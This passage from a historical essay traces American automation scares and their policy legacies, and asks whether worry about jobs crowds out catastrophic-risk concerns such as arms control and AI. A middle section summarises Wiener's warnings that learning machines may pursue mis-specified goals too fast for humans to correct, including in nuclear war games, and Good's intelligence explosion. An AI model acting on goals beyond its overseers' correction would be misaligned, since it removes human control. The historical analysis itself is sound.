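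The other proposals that survived all had purposes unrelated to automation, but so did those that failed. By 1970 supporters of a guaranteed income were talking about welfare, and by 1975 supporters of public jobs were talking about the recession. A second purpose can sustain support for a proposal after the fear of automation fades, but Congress may still reject it or later end it.

The programmes that survived differ most clearly from those that failed in whom they help. Supplemental Security Income goes to people whom few voters expect to work, and the tax credit goes to people who already have jobs. Congress rejected the income floor and abolished the public jobs, both of which were also meant for people who could work but had no job, including workers displaced by machines. Apart from unemployment insurance, which is temporary, the surviving income programmes would do little for those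 workers if new jobs failed to appear.

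## Why attention to automation rises and falls

The automation scare ended in less than two years. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee urged President Johnson to prepare for an economy without enough jobs. By December 1965 the Labor Department had removed "Automation" from an office's title. The American Interest says the debate ended "almost in an instant". People have since forgotten and rediscovered the subject several times.

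### Why the debate ended in 1965 and 1966

Attention to automation fell mainly because unemployment, the alarmists' best evidence, fell. Unemployment dropped below 4 percent after the 1964 tax cut and the military build-up that followed, and by the end of 1968 it was 3.4 percent.

The economic worries of 1966 were close to the opposite of those of 1961. Consumer prices rose by 2.9 percent that year, compared with 1.6 percent in 1965, and employers complained that they couldn't find workers. A machine tool that replaces 18 people is much less frightening when the factory has other jobs for them.

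Vietnam and civil rights also filled the news, which may partly explain why attention to automation fell. The number of American troops in Vietnam rose from about 184,000 at the end of 1965 to 385,000 a year later. But civil rights was already the biggest domestic story in 1963 and 1964, when worry about automation was at its height, and Congress acted on all three issues in the summer of 1964. Johnson signed the law creating the Commission seven weeks after he signed the Civil Rights Act, and twelve days after Congress authorized him to use force in Vietnam. Attention to automation collapsed only when unemployment fell.

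Some of the worry also moved into other causes. At the March on Washington in 1963, the union leader A. Philip Randolph asked what use a fair employment law would be if automation destroyed the jobs of millions of workers, black and white. Three years later he was promoting a "Freedom Budget", a ten-year federal plan to achieve full employment and end poverty. He still wanted the government to guarantee jobs, but his argument no longer depended on automation.

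People still expected machines to reduce the need for work. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener predicted in 1967 that by 2000 the lower middle class would work only two thirds as many hours as in 1965. The sociologist David Riesman had earlier proposed a federal Office of Recreation to help Americans cope with their free time. According to The American Interest, writers worried about what people would do with abundance when the economy was doing well, but saw the same technology as a nightmare when it slumped.

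By the early 1970s many people had turned against abundance. Students at Berkeley treated the computer punch card as a symbol of a university that processed them like data, and some burned their registration cards along with their draft cards. In 1972 the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth* used a computer simulation to argue that industrial growth was heading for collapse. Anyone persuaded by it had reason to worry about continued factory production, regardless of how many people the factories employed.

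### Two accounts of attention

The best-known explanation of such reversals is the issue-attention cycle, which the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. It has five stages. At first, few people other than experts notice a problem. Then the public discovers it with alarm and is enthusiastic about solving it. Next, people realize what a solution would cost. Interest then declines, and in the long final stage the problem gets only occasional attention. Downs thought this happened mostly to problems that hurt a minority, since the majority had little reason to remember them.

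Displacement fits that description well, but the order of events in the 1960s doesn't. In Downs's cycle, people lose interest because they have seen how much solving the problem would require. The Commission made its most expensive proposals, the guaranteed income and the public jobs, when interest had already fallen. High national unemployment, the part of the problem that had alarmed the majority, had also gone away for the time being.

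The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in the lasting effects of a burst of attention. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), their outline for a book on eight policy issues, argued that short periods of rapid change can affect policy for decades. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explained how this happens. Communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, and policy changes slowly. Occasionally an issue spreads beyond them and reaches Congress and the president. Newcomers then get involved, rewrite the rules and set up new institutions, which remain after the public and the politicians have turned to other issues.

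Baumgartner and Jones start from Herbert Simon's point that people can pay conscious attention to only one thing at a time. They think Congress and the presidency are similarly limited and can take up only a few prominent issues at once. But they think the government as a whole can work on thousands of issues at once, because each has its own specialists. Attention is therefore much scarcer at the top of government than inside its agencies.

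The two accounts partly agree, since Downs also believed that problems which had been through the cycle received more attention afterwards than problems nobody had yet discovered. For automation, he would predict that public debate would fade while displacement continued. Baumgartner and Jones would predict that the laws and offices of 1961 to 1964 would outlive the debate. Both predictions came true, but Baumgartner and Jones's account is better at explaining why the retraining programme survived than why it lost its purpose, a loss that began while the public was still worried about automation.

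Their theory also distinguishes waves of enthusiasm from waves of criticism. Enthusiasm for nuclear power, for example, led to the creation of agencies that promoted it, and later criticism ended their control over nuclear policy. The automation scare caused alarm, but hardly anyone wanted to stop automation. So Congress created programmes for workers but no agency with power over automation itself.

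### What the counts show

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on the federal government. It recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, and sorted them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. Once an area became busy, the government usually replaced its organizations rather than closing them, just as it replaced the retraining law and the automation office.

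The periods differ in length, because the "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" run to mid-1982. Dividing each period's count by its number of years gives a less uniform result.

| Policy area | Changes a year before the 1960s | In the 1960s | From 1970 to mid-1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 1.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Transport | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

Activity in welfare fell from its peak but stayed at about twice its old level, as Baumgartner and Jones would expect. Activity in transport fell below its starting level. Peters and Hogwood put the Labor Department's organizations under commerce, where activity rose from 2.6 changes a year in the 1950s to 4.2 in the 1960s and 5.0 afterwards. That is consistent with the scare having a lasting effect, but the category also covers everything the government did for business.

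They compared these changes with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade, and in four the government followed the public. The government acted first only in social welfare.

These figures don't include a yearly count of hearings, news stories or poll answers about automation. Automation was not one of Baumgartner and Jones's eight issues. Peters and Hogwood warned that war and the economy dominate answers to Gallup's question so heavily that smaller concerns may not appear. A person who feared automation in 1961 might have answered "unemployment".

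The evidence on crime is better. In the late 1960s, press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of people naming crime as the top problem rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972, after adjusting for inflation.

Küsters and Schneider (2025) searched Google's collection of English books for *What is Technological Unemployment?* and found that the phrase "technological unemployment" became common in the 1920s and the Depression. They also found 153 articles that used it in twelve leading economics journals, fewer than two a year over the century since it came into use. Economists' debate became more technical over time but more heated when the public was anxious. Word counts from books and journals are a poor guide to politics, however, and the alarmed writers of the 1960s generally preferred "automation"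 and "cybernation".

A low ranking in the polls can also mislead, because people can stop naming a problem first and still want the government to deal with it. Downs used environmental concern as his example, and by the end of the 1970s pollution had largely disappeared from poll lists of the biggest problems. But Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed a decade of surveys and found that support for environmental protection had lasted.

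### Three other waves

The 1960s are one case, and Americans have had at least three comparable alarms.

| | 1930s | Late 1970s and 1980s | 2013 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Machinery would cause chronic, growing unemployment | Many people would lose their work over 30 to 40 years | 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk |
| Unemployment | About 25 percent in 1933, 14.6 percent in 1940 | 10.8 percent in late 1982, 5.5 percent in 1988 | 7.4 percent in 2013, 3.5 percent in early 2020 |
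| Official response | A federal research project from 1935, hearings in 1940 | A National Academies study in 1987, a law on layoff notice in 1988 | A White House report in 2016, an official study ordered at the end of 2020 |
| Ten years later | The research project had closed, but broader laws on unemployment survived | The notice law survived | No programme for workers displaced by AI |

### The 1930s

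This alarm began before the Depression. In 1927 James Davis, President Calvin Coolidge's labor secretary, asked whether automatic machinery would leave the country with "chronic and increasing unemployment", according to *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future* from ITIF, a think tank that favours faster innovation. The New York Times reported in the same decade that machines seemed to be driving men out of the factories, although unemployment was only 4.2 percent, according to History News Network's *The Future of Work, a History*.

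The Depression led the federal government to study technological unemployment, which had until then been a topic for newspapers. In 1935 the Works Progress Administration, which ran public jobs for the unemployed, set up a National Research Project to study how new industrial techniques affected employment. Its director, David Weintraub, calculated in 1937 that output would have to be about a fifth higher than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to its 1929 level, because productivity and the labour force had both grown. The Commission used much the same arithmetic almost thirty years later. In January 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt told Congress that the country had not found work for the surplus labour its industrial efficiency had created. A committee of legislators and officials held hearings on technology that spring.

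Economists in the same decade also worried about too little invention. In 1938, Alvin Hansen feared that invention was running out and that growth might end with it. *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (Vickers and Ziebarth 2019) uses him as an example of how such worries often appear when growth is weak but technology seems to be changing fast. Economists could blame the same slump on too much invention or too little, which suggests that unemployment was driving the debate more than their knowledge of machines.

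War production ended the 1930s wave of attention to automation. Unemployment was down to 1.2 percent in 1944, and the Works Progress Administration had closed the year before, which ended its research project. The institutions that lasted dealt with unemployment in general. Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935 and, fearing another depression, passed the Employment Act in 1946. The 1930s indirectly helped the next wave gain attention, because the act set up the Joint Committee on the Economic Report, whose subcommittee held the automation hearings of 1955.

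### The neglect after 1973

Unemployment reached 9 percent in May 1975, well above its peak during the automation scare, but there was no second scare. The American Interest considers this lack of alarm worse than any mistake the forecasters of the 1960s made. Automation began to do heavy damage to American industry after the recession of 1973–74, when the country had stopped arguing about it.

Factory employment peaked at about 19.6 million in 1979 and was down to 11.5 million by early 2010. Output generally grew over those decades, so the forecasts of the 1960s were partly right about manufacturing. Economists disagree about how much of the loss machines caused. Some attribute most of the later decline to trade and outsourcing, while Carl Benedikt Frey, an Oxford economist, puts more weight on robots. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, he cites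 an estimate that each robot replaced about 3.3 American jobs. But industrial robots were rare in the 1970s, so they can't account for the early losses.

Both sources agree that politicians blamed foreign competition, first from Japan and later from Mexico and China. Foreign competitors are an easier target than machines, because voters can see an imported car and the government can put a tariff on it. The oil shock gave people another explanation for the slump of 1974–75. Productivity was also growing slowly across the economy, which made it hard to argue that machines were taking over.

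The programmes left over from the 1960s were not much help, since training had turned towards the poor and Trade Adjustment Assistance covered only jobs lost to imports. The most important federal response may have been an unplanned one, the growth of Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays people who can no longer work because of a disability. Vickers and Ziebarth argue that this growth became a major response to the decline of factory employment while Congress failed to act. Congress added disability insurance in 1956, not in the Social Security Act of 1935 as they write, and did so for reasons unrelated to the automation hearings that had begun the year before. Eligibility did not depend on why a job had disappeared, so a former steelworker with a bad back could qualify whether automation, a recession or Japanese competition had closed his plant.

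### Microelectronics and the 1980s

The next alarm came with the microprocessor, which put a computer's central circuits on a single chip. In Britain a 1978 BBC documentary, *Now the Chips Are Down*, started a national argument about whether there would be any work left. In the United States the subject became prominent during the deep recession of the early 1980s.

Wassily Leontief, a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 1983 that over the next 30 to 40 years many people would lose their work, "creating massive problems of unemployment and dislocation". He compared workers to horses, as the reviewer of the Commission's report had in 1966. Nils Nilsson, a leading AI researcher, wrote in 1984 that the country's leaders should give up full employment as a goal. The 40 years ended in 2023, when American unemployment averaged 3.6 percent.

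The official response was calmer. The Labor Department began a regular survey of displaced workers in 1984. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment published a study of how to help displaced adults find new jobs. A National Academies panel on technology and employment reported in 1987 that the jobs created by growing output would continue to outnumber those lost to new methods of production. This was close to what the Commission had concluded. The panel also wanted workers to have advance notice of permanent layoffs.

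A law Congress passed in 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. President Reagan had vetoed a trade bill containing the requirement that May, but he let a separate notice bill become law without his signature. Unions had campaigned for the requirement because of factory closures, many of which they blamed on imports. Like the retraining law, it applies whatever the cause of the layoff.

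The notice law is still in force. Workers enforce it by suing, so it needs no annual appropriation and has no large agency that Congress could abolish. The survey of displaced workers has also survived. The Office of Technology Assessment, which had done some of the most careful work on the subject, was gone by 1995. Baumgartner and Jones's theory gives no particular reason to expect that the institution that best understood the problem would be the one that did not survive.

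### From the 47 percent to Andrew Yang

In 2013 Frey and his Oxford colleague Michael Osborne published the forecast that defined the next wave of attention to automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers judged by hand whether computers could do the work of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on the skills each job requires. They classed jobs with an estimated probability of automation above 70 percent as high risk, and 47 percent of American workers held such jobs.

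Frey and Osborne thought these jobs might be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two". They didn't estimate how many employers would automate, or how many new jobs would appear. The press often reported the figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Other economists looked at the tasks within each job and put only about 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. *The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) traces such differences to researchers' choice of model.

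The timing resembled 1961. Unemployment was still above 7 percent four years after a severe recession had ended, and some forecasters concluded that technology would keep it from ever falling much. There were also impressive machines, above all the self-driving car.

By the time the White House published *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* in December 2016, unemployment was 4.7 percent. President Barack Obama's advisers, with a month left in office, recommended investment in AI, more education and training, and a stronger safety net. The following March the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away.

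In 1966 a change in the economy ended the debate over automation, but in the late 2010s the debate continued through an economic boom. Bill Gates proposed taxing robots. A 2017 Pew survey found that 85 percent of Americans favoured policies limiting machines to dangerous work, and in 2019 Bill de Blasio, the mayor of New York, promised to require companies to get a permit before automating jobs away. Andrew Yang predicted in 2018 that self-driving vehicles would put a million truck drivers out of work within a few years, and he ran for the Democratic presidential nomination on a basic income of $1,000 a month. He left the race in February 2020, when unemployment was 3.5 percent.

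This wave of concern may have lasted partly because of who voiced it. The American Interest points out that entrepreneurs and technologists had little to say in the 1960s, when the new machines came from large, staid companies. In the 2010s, some of the industry's best-known people warned about its products, and they had money and an audience regardless of the unemployment rate. Slow wage growth also gave people a grievance that the unemployment rate did not capture.

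Very little came of this attention. On 1 January 2021 Congress enacted a law to promote AI research that also ordered a study of AI's effects on the workforce, which the National Academies published in 2024. The $1,200 that the government sent most adults in the spring of 2020 was a response to the pandemic rather than to automation. The White House report came out ten years ago this month, and Congress still has no programme for workers displaced by AI. Of all the waves, this one gives the least support to Baumgartner and Jones's account, although they did say that reaching the national agenda doesn't guarantee a major change.

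### Technology or the business cycle

Attention did not follow the number of jobs technology was destroying. ITIF (2017) analysed census data on occupations and calculated that technology eliminated fewer jobs relative to those it created between 2010 and 2015 than in any decade since the Second World War. The 47 percent estimate became famous in those same years. ITIF has a stake in the answer, and deciding which jobs technology has eliminated involves a good deal of judgement. But the neglect of automation after 1973 supports the same conclusion, since factory workers were then losing jobs with little debate about machines. *Technology and jobs* (2022), a review of 127 studies, found that technology's net effect on employment since the 1980s was more positive than negative, so aggregate job losses can't easily explain the later alarms either.

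The business cycle is a better explanation, but mainly of what governments did. Newspapers and politicians worried about machines even in prosperous periods, such as the late 1920s, 1955 and the late 2010s, but this led only to a set of hearings in 1955 and a report in 2016. The federal research of the 1930s, the retraining law of 1962 and the studies and notice law of the 1980s all followed severe or repeated recessions. Legislators seem to spend money or impose duties on employers only when many of their constituents are unemployed, and even then they tend to pass laws that cover unemployment from any cause.

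A recession alone is not enough to draw attention to automation, as in 1975, when people out of work could blame the oil shock and imported cars instead. Vickers and Ziebarth's combination fits most of the record: weak growth and technology that seems to be advancing fast, whether or not it is. The engine-block line, the microchip and the driverless car were new and easy to picture, and each became a symbol of lost jobs before anyone knew how many it would replace.

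This explanation rests on only a few episodes, and people remember the waves because they attracted attention, so there may be other periods like the 1970s that nobody has included. It also fits the late 2010s less well than the other episodes, because interest in automation lasted through several years of falling unemployment, whereas in 1966 it faded as unemployment fell.

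## Whether warnings of catastrophe gained from the automation scare

The automation scare coincided with some of the most dangerous years of the Cold War, and several people warned about jobs and catastrophe at the same time. If worry about jobs takes attention from larger dangers, nuclear arms control should have suffered in the early 1960s. If it helps, these people should have had more success with their warnings about catastrophe because they also warned about jobs. In March 1964, a group of them sent President Johnson a memorandum that contained both warnings.

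### What the Triple Revolution memorandum said

W. H. Ferry, Gerard Piel and Robert Theobald prepared the Ad Hoc Committee's memorandum. Piel was the publisher of Scientific American, and Theobald was an economist. Ferry was a vice president of the Fund for the Republic and worked at its think tank in Santa Barbara, which had also published Michael's *Cybernation*. The 34 people who signed the printed version included the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the Detroit car worker James Boggs, and Todd Gitlin, the president of Students for a Democratic Society.

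Many of the signers were better known for opposing war than for studying machines. Linus Pauling had won the Nobel Peace Prize after campaigning against nuclear tests. Stewart Meacham was the peace secretary of a Quaker organization. Bayard Rustin, who had organized the March on Washington, ran the War Resisters League.

Yet the memorandum said little about the bomb. It described three revolutions: cybernation, a worldwide demand for human rights, and new weapons that "cannot win wars but which can obliterate civilization". The weapons got four sentences at the start, two paragraphs about jobs that depended on military spending, and a few scattered lines after that. Human rights got somewhat more space, though mostly in connection with Black unemployment, and nearly everything else was about cybernation.

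The Ad Hoc Committee called peace "the supreme issue", but thought Americans could not debate it reasonably until the country had fair policies on cybernation and civil rights. This was an early argument for reinforcement, because it implied that solving the jobs problem would make the politics of peace easier.

Workers who were already afraid of machines had a good economic reason to oppose disarmament, unless the government had a plan to spend the money saved on something else. The Committee estimated that military and space spending directly employed 6 to 8 million people and supported at least as many other jobs. Together, these were about a fifth of the country's 69 million jobs, at a time when roughly 4 million people were officially unemployed.

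The Committee's main demand was an adequate income for everyone as a matter of right. For the transition it proposed nine measures, including federal programmes to train another 100,000 teachers a year, at least $2 billion a year for public works and up to a million new homes a year. Theobald and Boggs disagreed with these measures, which they thought suited the old economy better than the new one, because they expected machines to take any new conventional jobs.

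The Committee wanted the government to encourage cybernation but also to use its licensing power to regulate how fast and in what direction it developed. Few prominent proposals of the period went that far. None of the nine measures would have limited weapons. The closest was a plan to turn disused military bases over to communities and schools.

The evidence for a revolution in production was thin. The Committee said that output per man-hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, but those were years of recovery from a recession, and the rate was only slightly above the 3.2 percent average that the Commission later reported for 1947 to 1965.

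### How officials, the press and economists answered

Lee White, an assistant special counsel to the president, replied on 6 April. He listed what Johnson was already doing about poverty and technological change and promised "thoughtful consideration". He mentioned a new committee on the economic effects of disarmament but did not discuss nuclear weapons themselves.

The memorandum can't have prompted the Commission, because Johnson had already proposed it. In its covering letter, the Committee praised his proposal but predicted that such tactics would fall short.

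The press was much more interested. Over 500 newspapers and magazines covered the memorandum in about a year, according to the conservative journal Modern Age, and the trade paper Advertising Age printed the full text.

The argument that followed was about work and income. A critic in Modern Age called the memorandum "mainly an analysis of the relation between automation and unemployment" and much of it a fantasy. The critic pointed out that American workers had taken about 40 percent of their productivity gains as shorter hours and the rest as higher pay, and thought a 30-hour week might arrive in 25 years without any revolution. On the left, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) agreed with the Committee's analysis but argued that capitalism could not resolve the problem.

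Daniel Bell, who sat on the Commission, complained in The New York Review of Books that Michael and others had an "apocalyptic vision" of computers. Another article in the Review similarly argued that only 14 of the large industries the Labor Department had studied could possibly use computers to control production, and that eight of those were already highly mechanized. The Commission also rejected the extreme forecast.

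In a sermon at Washington's National Cathedral on 31 March 1968, four days before his death, Martin Luther King spoke of automation, nuclear weapons and human rights as a "triple revolution". This is the best sign that the memorandum carried the nuclear warning to a wider audience. But King had opposed nuclear weapons since the 1950s, so the memorandum probably gave him a way to organize his sermon rather than a new cause.

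### Arms control in the same years

Arms control made its first major advances while worry about automation was at its height.

| Year | Arms control | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Congress creates the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in September | The Senate passes the retraining bill in August |
| 1963 | Negotiators initial a nuclear test ban on 25 July, and the Senate approves it in September | Senator Javits proposes an automation commission on 25 July |
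| 1964 | China tests its first nuclear bomb in October | Congress creates the Commission in August |
| 1968 | Countries begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July | The public debate has been over for about two years |

The same politicians often worked on both automation and disarmament. In his speech of 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked for worker retraining and announced that he would propose a stronger disarmament agency. Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, who led the campaign for that agency in the Senate, introduced one of the bills for an automation commission in January 1964. Even if these men had a limited capacity for worry, as Herbert Simon assumed, they were able to take up both subjects.

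There is little sign that the scare helped arms control either. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, came after the scare had ended. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and China's first bomb explain the treaties much better. Arms control also had its own supporters. The United Nations Association of the USA's *Peace-Keeping and Security in the Search for Disarmament* (1965) describes a disarmament conference in New York in May 1965 whose sponsors included a Catholic peace association and the Council for a Livable World, founded by the physicist Leo Szilard.

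The debates over automation and arms control overlapped on defence jobs. In a letter to the U.S. Senate in June 1964, the Atomic Energy Commission, which made the country's nuclear weapons, asked that any study of automation and manpower include the effects of future defence cuts. Senator Clark wanted something similar. Congress left disarmament out of the automation commission's duties, so supporters of arms control lost a chance to get a plan for displaced defence workers from the automation debate.

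The automation scare probably had little effect on arms control at the time, because the treaties eliminated few American jobs. The test ban let the United States continue testing underground, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted other countries. Deep cuts in weapons would have threatened more jobs, but disputes with the Soviet Union over inspection are enough to explain why those cuts didn't happen.

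Worry about radioactive fallout helped the test ban much more than worry about automation did. Nuclear tests in the atmosphere were spreading fallout that turned up in milk and in children's teeth. Pauling collected the signatures of thousands of scientists against testing, largely because fallout could harm people's health. Parents worried about milk and people worried about nuclear war could support the same treaty, but retraining machinists did nothing to reduce the nuclear danger. However, the fallout campaign also weakened once it had succeeded. Most tests moved underground, public interest faded, and the United States continued testing until 1992.

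### Wiener's warnings about jobs and control

Fear for jobs and fear of losing control of machines had more in common, because both were about computers. Norbert Wiener warned about both. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he predicted an "abrupt and final cessation" of demand for factory workers who did purely repetitive tasks. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* quotes his complaint that union officials knew about wages and shop disputes but were "totally unprepared" for questions about the existence of labour.

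Wiener had already combined the two warnings in 1949, in an essay that The New York Times asked for but never printed. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, by a project critical of alarm about technology, quotes his prediction of an "industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". He also warned in the essay that machines would do what people asked, even when people asked for the wrong thing.

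Wiener (1960) gave his fullest account of the second danger in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in Science in May 1960. Despite its title, the paper did not discuss unemployment. Wiener began with a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move. From time to time it reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit those it had won. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it.

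Wiener concluded from this that a learning machine can use strategies its designer did not foresee and may not understand until it is too late. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it, but a fast enough machine will have finished before they know anything is wrong. He therefore also concluded that they have to be sure in advance that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

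Wiener warned that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody wanted. He was more worried about nuclear war. He thought the armed forces might well use learning machines to decide when to launch. No machine could learn this from real experience, because enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and still destroy the country.

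### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the best-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* that September. A machine "is not a genie", he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these".

This is a good answer to people who feared that machines would develop wishes of their own, but it doesn't answer Wiener's main argument. The bottle factory has no wishes of its own and ruins its owner by following his instructions. The extra steps it works out are the sort of subsidiary intentions that Samuel described. Samuel understood how his program learned, but he still couldn't foresee its moves well enough to beat it.

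Samuel continued to reassure people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* that programs would one day instruct machines to design more powerful machines, but only after people had learned to show them how, so people would stay in charge.

The Fortune article *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) also repeated an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. At those prices, Burck's own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each give a total of about $10.5 billion, less than half the cost of the Apollo Moon programme.

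Still, Burck's article shows that at least one writer could consider the jobs forecast wrong without rejecting other warnings about machines. He dismissed the fear of mass unemployment in a paragraph and called the Ad Hoc Committee "offbeat", but he spent most of a long article on two other fears, that machines would surpass people and that people would hand important decisions to them. He thought the warnings about decisions were one-sided, but he took them seriously.

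Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, was less careful about this distinction. He wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and that Wiener's fears had turned out to be largely unjustified, without separating the danger to jobs from the danger of losing control. He did admit that computers had advanced in ways nobody could have foreseen in 1952.

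### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, went further than Wiener in one respect. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass" any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

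That condition is now famous as a warning, but Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) was mainly an argument for building such a machine. Good began by saying that the survival of man depended on building one early. A policymaker who took his advice in 1965 would have funded more research on artificial intelligence.

Good wrote the paper at the height of the automation scare. According to flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, he based it on talks from October 1962 and January 1963 and finished the first draft that April. He thanked a typist at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon. His ideas were therefore not far from people in government, but they didn't become part of the public argument about automation.

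### Whether the government took up the warnings about control

The scare probably helped Wiener get publicity. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether computers would take many more jobs, whether they might get the upper hand, and whether they could start a nuclear war. He said they would take the jobs. He also said they could get the upper hand if people were too lazy or cowardly to make their own decisions, in which case the result would be "suicide" rather than murder. He thought it foolish to build systems that would tell people when to push the nuclear button, and better to build ones that would show them what would happen if they pushed it and when not to.

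Wiener died on 18 March 1964, four days before the date on the Committee's letter to Johnson. Its memorandum covered jobs and nuclear weapons, two of the three dangers he had discussed in the interview. It warned that Americans were losing control of their future, but it did not warn that a machine might pursue the wrong purpose too fast for anyone to stop it.

Officials didn't take up the danger of losing control of machines either. In June and July 1964, ten departments and agencies wrote to the Senate about the proposed Commission. They discussed displaced workers, productivity, community needs and defence cuts. None of them mentioned losing control, not even the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, which were closest to the push-button war that Wiener feared.

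Congress held so many hearings on automation that a witness may well have repeated Wiener's warning, but the warning did not shape the retraining law, the law that created the Commission or the Commission's main recommendations.

The government did act to keep nuclear weapons under human control. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered electronic locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, and a year later the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link. But the automation debate played no part in these decisions, which officials made through military and diplomatic channels because they were concerned about theft, unauthorized use and misunderstandings.

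### How much one decade can establish

Warnings about control got little official attention, but Congress would probably have ignored them even if nobody had been worried about unemployment. In 1964 no chess program could play much better than an advanced novice. A legislator who fully agreed with Wiener would have had almost nothing to regulate, apart from the military systems he could not see.

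The comparison with arms control has a different weakness, because factory machines and nuclear missiles were separate technologies with separate laws, experts and lobbies. A single rule about advanced AI, such as requiring a licence to operate it, could affect both jobs and catastrophic risk. Campaigners on the two issues would therefore have more reason to work together than in the 1960s, but also more to fight over. Arms control also depended on the Soviet Union and on presidents who conducted the negotiations themselves, so it needed less from Congress than most domestic policies do.

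The United States both worried about jobs and acted on a catastrophic danger in 1961 and 1963, so worry about jobs does not always prevent a government from acting on such a danger. Evidence from one country in one decade can't show whether arms control would have gone further without the automation scare, or how often the two concerns compete.

The automation scare is an even weaker test of whether worry about jobs strengthens warnings of catastrophe. The Ad Hoc Committee included some of the country's most committed opponents of nuclear weapons, but it asked for nothing on arms control and hoped that a fair response to cybernation would make peace easier to discuss. Unemployment then fell, partly because of the Vietnam War, and the country never tried the guaranteed income the committee had demanded.

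## Whether concern about AI and jobs takes attention from catastrophic risk

Congress dealt with automation and nuclear weapons separately in the early 1960s. Job losses and catastrophes from AI are harder to deal with separately, because the same companies' products may cause both and the same legislators have to decide what to do about each.

The argument that the two concerns compete rests on the idea that people can only worry about so much. Job losses then have an advantage because they are nearer and easier to picture. A voter may have a daughter who can't find her first job, but nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe. Legislators also notice what is about to affect their voters. Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat, warned that people in congressional districts were "going to start feeling impacts very soon", in remarks his office republished. Congress has limited time, so the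 more it spends on layoffs, the less it has for dangerous AI systems.

The last step is doubtful, because time spent on jobs could come from highways or tax law as easily as from catastrophic risk. It could even come from other AI business. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026), on 1 December, was about how AI is improving American lives. If the members had discussed layoffs that day instead, they would not have taken any time from catastrophic risk. Showing that one concern takes attention from the other therefore requires evidence that attention moves between them, as well as evidence that it is limited.

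### The finite pool of worry

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, which the psychologist Elke Weber developed in the 1990s, people have a limited capacity for concern, so an immediate threat can crowd out a distant or abstract one. Researchers have often tested it on climate change, which is a useful comparison because many people find it, like catastrophic AI risk, distant and hard to picture.

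Evidence from the 2008 recession fit the hypothesis fairly well. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews British and American studies in which concern about the climate seemed to fall as the economy got worse. These results are the most relevant to AI because the worry that displaced climate change was economic.

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis did worse in a harsher test, the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into the country's lockdown. They asked four questions about how serious climate change was. Answers to three did not change significantly, while answers to the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. When the researchers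 asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

But people talked about the climate much less. In the year before the pandemic, 0.145 percent of tweets from the United Kingdom included the word "climate". From March to August 2020 the share was 0.064 percent, a fall of more than half. The pre-pandemic year included school strikes and the Extinction Rebellion protests, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal.

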